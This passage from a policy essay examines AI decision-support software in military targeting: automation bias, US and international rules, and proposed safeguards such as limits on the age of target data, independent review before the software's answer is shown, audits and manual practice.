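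If the software estimates that a strike on a warehouse would kill two civilians and the limit is five, the officer can approve the strike at once. Two deaths might not be excessive if 200 rockets are about to leave for the front, but they might well be excessive if the building holds a few broken launch tubes. The estimate is the same in both cases. It may also leave out harm that is harder to count, such as a clinic losing its electricity.

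The first figure can also influence later ones, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who learns that the clinic has opened a night ward may raise the estimate from two to four instead of working it out again. In a test by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time, which suggests that experts are vulnerable to anchoring. Dorsey offers no similar measurements for commanders, so the argument about proportionality remains mostly theoretical.

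One reply is that the United States meant the limits to send difficult cases to a higher commander, not to decide what was lawful, as the law professor Geoffrey Corn explains. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. A numerical limit can also restrain commanders, as the Israeli army's limit on civilian deaths reportedly did when the army lowered it. But that example also supports Dorsey, because changing the limit seems to have had more effect than anyone's judgement about a particular house.

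Defenders of Israel's practice dispute how much the software does. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says the military uses AI only in the early intelligence stage, before corroboration and legal review. Some officers, however, described much lighter checks.

A fair comparison must also be realistic about people. Articles of War's *Deciding with AI Systems* criticises the assumption that military decision-makers reason without emotion or personal bias. A tired commander without an estimate might give even less thought to the clinic. Dorsey accepts that software can help protect civilians and objects mainly to letting it replace the judgement. A headquarters could respect that distinction by treating a high estimate as a reason to ask a superior, but never treating a low one as permission to strike.

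### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The main US policy on human judgement and autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. Under this directive, as Oliverio summarises it, whoever commands or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to apply an appropriate degree of human judgement to the use of force. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

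The Patriot air-defence system falls within these terms even in manual mode, because the software that detects the target is part of a weapon. Maven is harder to classify when it sends an approved target straight to a rocket launcher. A program that only ranks 1,000 buildings for a planner, days before anyone assigns an aircraft, is even less like a weapon. A directive about weapons therefore fits it poorly, even though its ranking may have more influence on who dies than the Patriot's display does.

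The law of war, the targeting manual and the rules of engagement still apply to the planner. But a weapons policy does not specify how accurate a ranking must be, how much evidence the planner must see or how long the planner must have to reject the ranking. Even for weapons, "appropriate" judgement is a flexible standard, and an officer who approves a target in ten seconds has formally exercised judgement.

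Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal reviews of new weapons. Blanchard and Bruun say it is also unclear how far this duty extends to decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the duty covers both software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use their weapons. On that view, a ranking program would need a review even though it cannot fire a weapon.

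On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass laws, heard evidence on AI and human rights in war. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a compressed kill chain makes it hard to establish whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike. Anna Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher, said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation.

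Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought lawmakers should ask less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular place, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said small changes in such a system's inputs can produce very different results, and recommendations from complex systems can be hard to reconstruct. These questions are more useful than the directive's categories because they apply equally to a Patriot battery and to a system that lists buildings as targets.

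### Where the international talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years, mainly in a group of government experts in Geneva. Decision support is not a formal topic there because, at least in theory, a person still makes the targeting decision, as Nadibaidze explains in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*. States also discuss military AI in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly and at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found no international forum dedicated to regulating decision-support software.

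| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Negotiators could use a decade of work on human control | Those talks avoid focusing on AI in particular, and the many uses of decision support could overload them |
| Start a separate process | Negotiators could also consider data collection, human rights and uses outside targeting | It would need time, money and new research, and its rules might conflict with those for autonomous weapons |
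| Take no specific approach | States would stay flexible and could discuss all military AI together | The results would probably be too general to address the particular risks |

Blanchard and Bruun consider all three defensible and ask states to think about whether they need a dedicated process. Amoroso and colleagues want states to agree to extend "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, to software that only makes recommendations. People would have to be able to assess whether the software has interpreted its data correctly, reach an informed view of its recommendations, judge the likely effects of following them, and reject them.

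This test is stricter than requiring a person to approve each strike. An officer with only a name, an address and 20 seconds would fail it, but one with the original video, enough time and the authority to refuse could pass. Amoroso and colleagues also want interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility and training that makes users more sceptical.

The checking could use up all the time the software saves, as they point out in discussing nuclear early warning. If AI detects a launch three minutes sooner but people need five minutes to establish whether the detection is real, the country's leader has two fewer minutes to decide. Losing that time is a poor reason to skip the check, though it may be a good reason not to use the software for this purpose.

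No binding treaty on these lines existed in 2026, when Amoroso and colleagues called for one. They suggest raising the issue at the REAIM summits and in reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They doubt that states will agree soon, because relations between the United States and China have worsened and some countries have withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their second choice is to put the same principles into national manuals, which could eventually help create customary law.

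### Letting slow targets stay slow

Commanders can change their own procedures without waiting for a treaty. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a policy brief first published in April 2025, recommends that they specify when, where and in what circumstances staff may use decision-support software. A headquarters could go further and reserve fast strikes for fleeting targets. Anyone requesting one would have to record how long the opportunity would last and what harm a day's delay would do. Other targets would go through the ordinary targeting cycle, even if the software had found them in seconds.

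The special cell for time-sensitive targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a force can run a separate fast route during a large war. But leadership targets also went through it and those strikes failed, so the example doesn't show that the route was safe. Under a stricter rule, staff will sometimes misjudge how long a target will stay and lose it. The main objection is that commanders would call everything urgent, as the US Air Force already complains they do. Recording why each target was called urgent would at least let someone check later how many of the fast strikes on buildings had a real deadline.

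For targets on the ordinary route, commanders could use part of the time saved for verification, for example by requiring an extra hour of checking for each target. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that people need this kind of delay to verify information, have doubts and assess the law.

However, extra time alone may achieve little. Looking for longer did not protect people from wrong advice in the face-matching experiment, and another hour with the Minab school's database entry would probably not have revealed the mistake. The hour has to produce new evidence, such as a fresh photograph or information from a call to someone who knows the area. Spending an hour on each of 200 targets would take 25 people a full eight-hour shift. Officers will object that the enemy can also use the hour, which is a serious problem when the target is a launcher but usually a minor one when it is a factory.

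### Refusing to strike on old data

A platform could also block a strike order unless someone has confirmed the target's current use within a set period. Unlocking the order would require a new, dated source, so nobody could renew the target's entry just by clicking on it.

The Pentagon reportedly had part of such a rule before Minab. In a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey describe, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said staff were supposed to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years. The analyst said they had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran and updated even those too slowly. Senior officials knew this and considered it acceptable.

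The wall between the school and the naval base was there by 2016, so even a five-year limit should have forced at least one review before the 2026 strike. The reviewer might still have missed the wall, but a block would have made the review much harder to skip. Central Command has since tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

Checking 200,000 sites every four years would be considerable but feasible work. At half an hour each, 50,000 checks a year would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 full-time analysts. Half an hour would allow only a quick look, and new photographs would cost extra. A headquarters could save effort by checking isolated runways less often than buildings near homes.

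A strict limit would stop some lawful strikes, particularly when clouds or air defences prevent anyone from taking new pictures. Commanders would therefore want to be able to override it. If they can, the system should record who overrides it and why, and someone should check how often this happens, because a commander who overrides half of the blocks has in effect removed the limit.

### Asking the reviewer before showing the machine's answer

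The yellow box and its label may be the first thing an analyst sees. The platform could instead show the original image and reports, have the analyst record an answer, which could be "I don't know", and only then reveal the software's assessment. If the analyst's answer and the software's assessment differed, a second person would look at the evidence.

The experiments give only limited support for having reviewers answer before they see the software's advice. Participants in the aircraft, drone and pathology tests did this, and some still gave up a correct answer after receiving bad advice. Answering first does create a record of when people changed their minds. Without that record, a headquarters cannot tell whether a reviewer agreed with the software independently or followed it.

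Two extra minutes per target would add about 33 hours of work for every 1,000 targets. Reviewers might also answer carelessly if they knew the machine's answer would appear next, or they might guess that the software had flagged every image they saw. Including some unflagged images would make guessing less useful, but it would take more of the reviewers' time and would be a bad idea during a real emergency.

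### Auditing decisions and practising without the software

An audit team could take a random sample of decisions and repeat each review from the original evidence. The sample should include rejected targets and some that the software never showed to anyone, because a check of approved strikes alone would miss launchers that the software overlooked. CSET's brief recommends regular certification for units and formal qualifications for people who use the software in lethal operations.

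Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If 2 per cent of approvals are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, while a sample of 200 has less than a 2 per cent chance. Even if auditors find no mistakes in 200 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 15 mistakes in 1,000 strikes. At an hour per case, the larger sample would take five people a week to review.

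Audits also have to continue for as long as people use the system. The Israeli army reportedly dropped later checks based on one sample from Lavender's list. The main weakness of audits is that they often come after the strike, when they can protect only people targeted later. Auditors may also be unable to establish what a destroyed building was. For planned strikes, they could do much of the work beforehand.

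Militaries can keep practising manual targeting, because staff may otherwise forget how to judge a target without the software. Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations could lose the ability to make complex assessments. Researchers have found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI support, though the effect may not be the same size in targeting.

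A headquarters could prepare one target list a month without recommendations and compare it with the software's list. This would take a day or more of staff time and would sometimes produce a worse list. Officers would need to switch off only the labels and rankings, so they could practise judgement without going back to spreadsheets and hand-copied coordinates. They would still need occasional exercises on paper to prepare for a complete failure of the platform.

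### A warehouse and a launcher

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse near a clinic is on tomorrow's target list, but nobody has confirmed its use for 14 months. The headquarters requires confirmation within the past 30 days for such buildings, so the platform blocks the strike order. Clouds delay the new photograph by two days. If it shows washing lines and children's bicycles, the rule has saved the families inside. If the building is still a rocket store, lorries may have taken 30 rockets to the front in the meantime, and soldiers may have died as a result. Planners could avoid most of that harm by requesting the photograph when the warehouse first goes on the list, not the day before the strike.

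Suppose the photograph shows only lorries. The reviewer, who has not yet seen the software's label, records "storehouse, contents unknown". The reviewer then sees that the software has labelled the building a likely rocket store. A second analyst spends 40 minutes on the disagreement, opens the informant's original report and finds that the informant was repeating what his cousin had told him. The force postpones the strike until it has better evidence. If the cousin was right, this delays a lawful strike, but the 40 minutes matter little in a cycle that takes three days.

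The launcher leaves much less time to deliberate. A drone films it stopping on the road near the clinic about four minutes before it can fire. Staff need three minutes to validate the target, choose a weapon, get approval and hit it. The video is seconds old, so it meets the age limit, but the record of the clinic is eight months old. If the platform blocks the strike because that record is too old, the launcher fires. A better rule would let the crew check the clinic's surroundings on live video, although the video cannot show how many patients are inside.

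Recording an independent answer takes the reviewer 15 seconds, which still fits the time available. If the reviewer writes "lorry carrying pipes" and the software labels the target "launcher", a two-minute second review would take too long, so the commander has to decide knowing that the two answers differ. Holding fire spares the driver if the reviewer is right, but allows the rockets to be launched if the software is right. For this kind of target, the headquarters could keep the independent answer and drop the second review.

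Once the launcher has fired, there is little doubt about what it is, but it may move. Articles of War's *Fighting at Machine Speed* notes that enemy artillery is always a military objective, but because it can move, its location may no longer be a valid target when the return fire arrives. A limit on the age of the last sighting, set in seconds, would help. If the sighting were 90 seconds old and past the limit, the crew would have to find the launcher again before shooting at a road that someone else may now be using.
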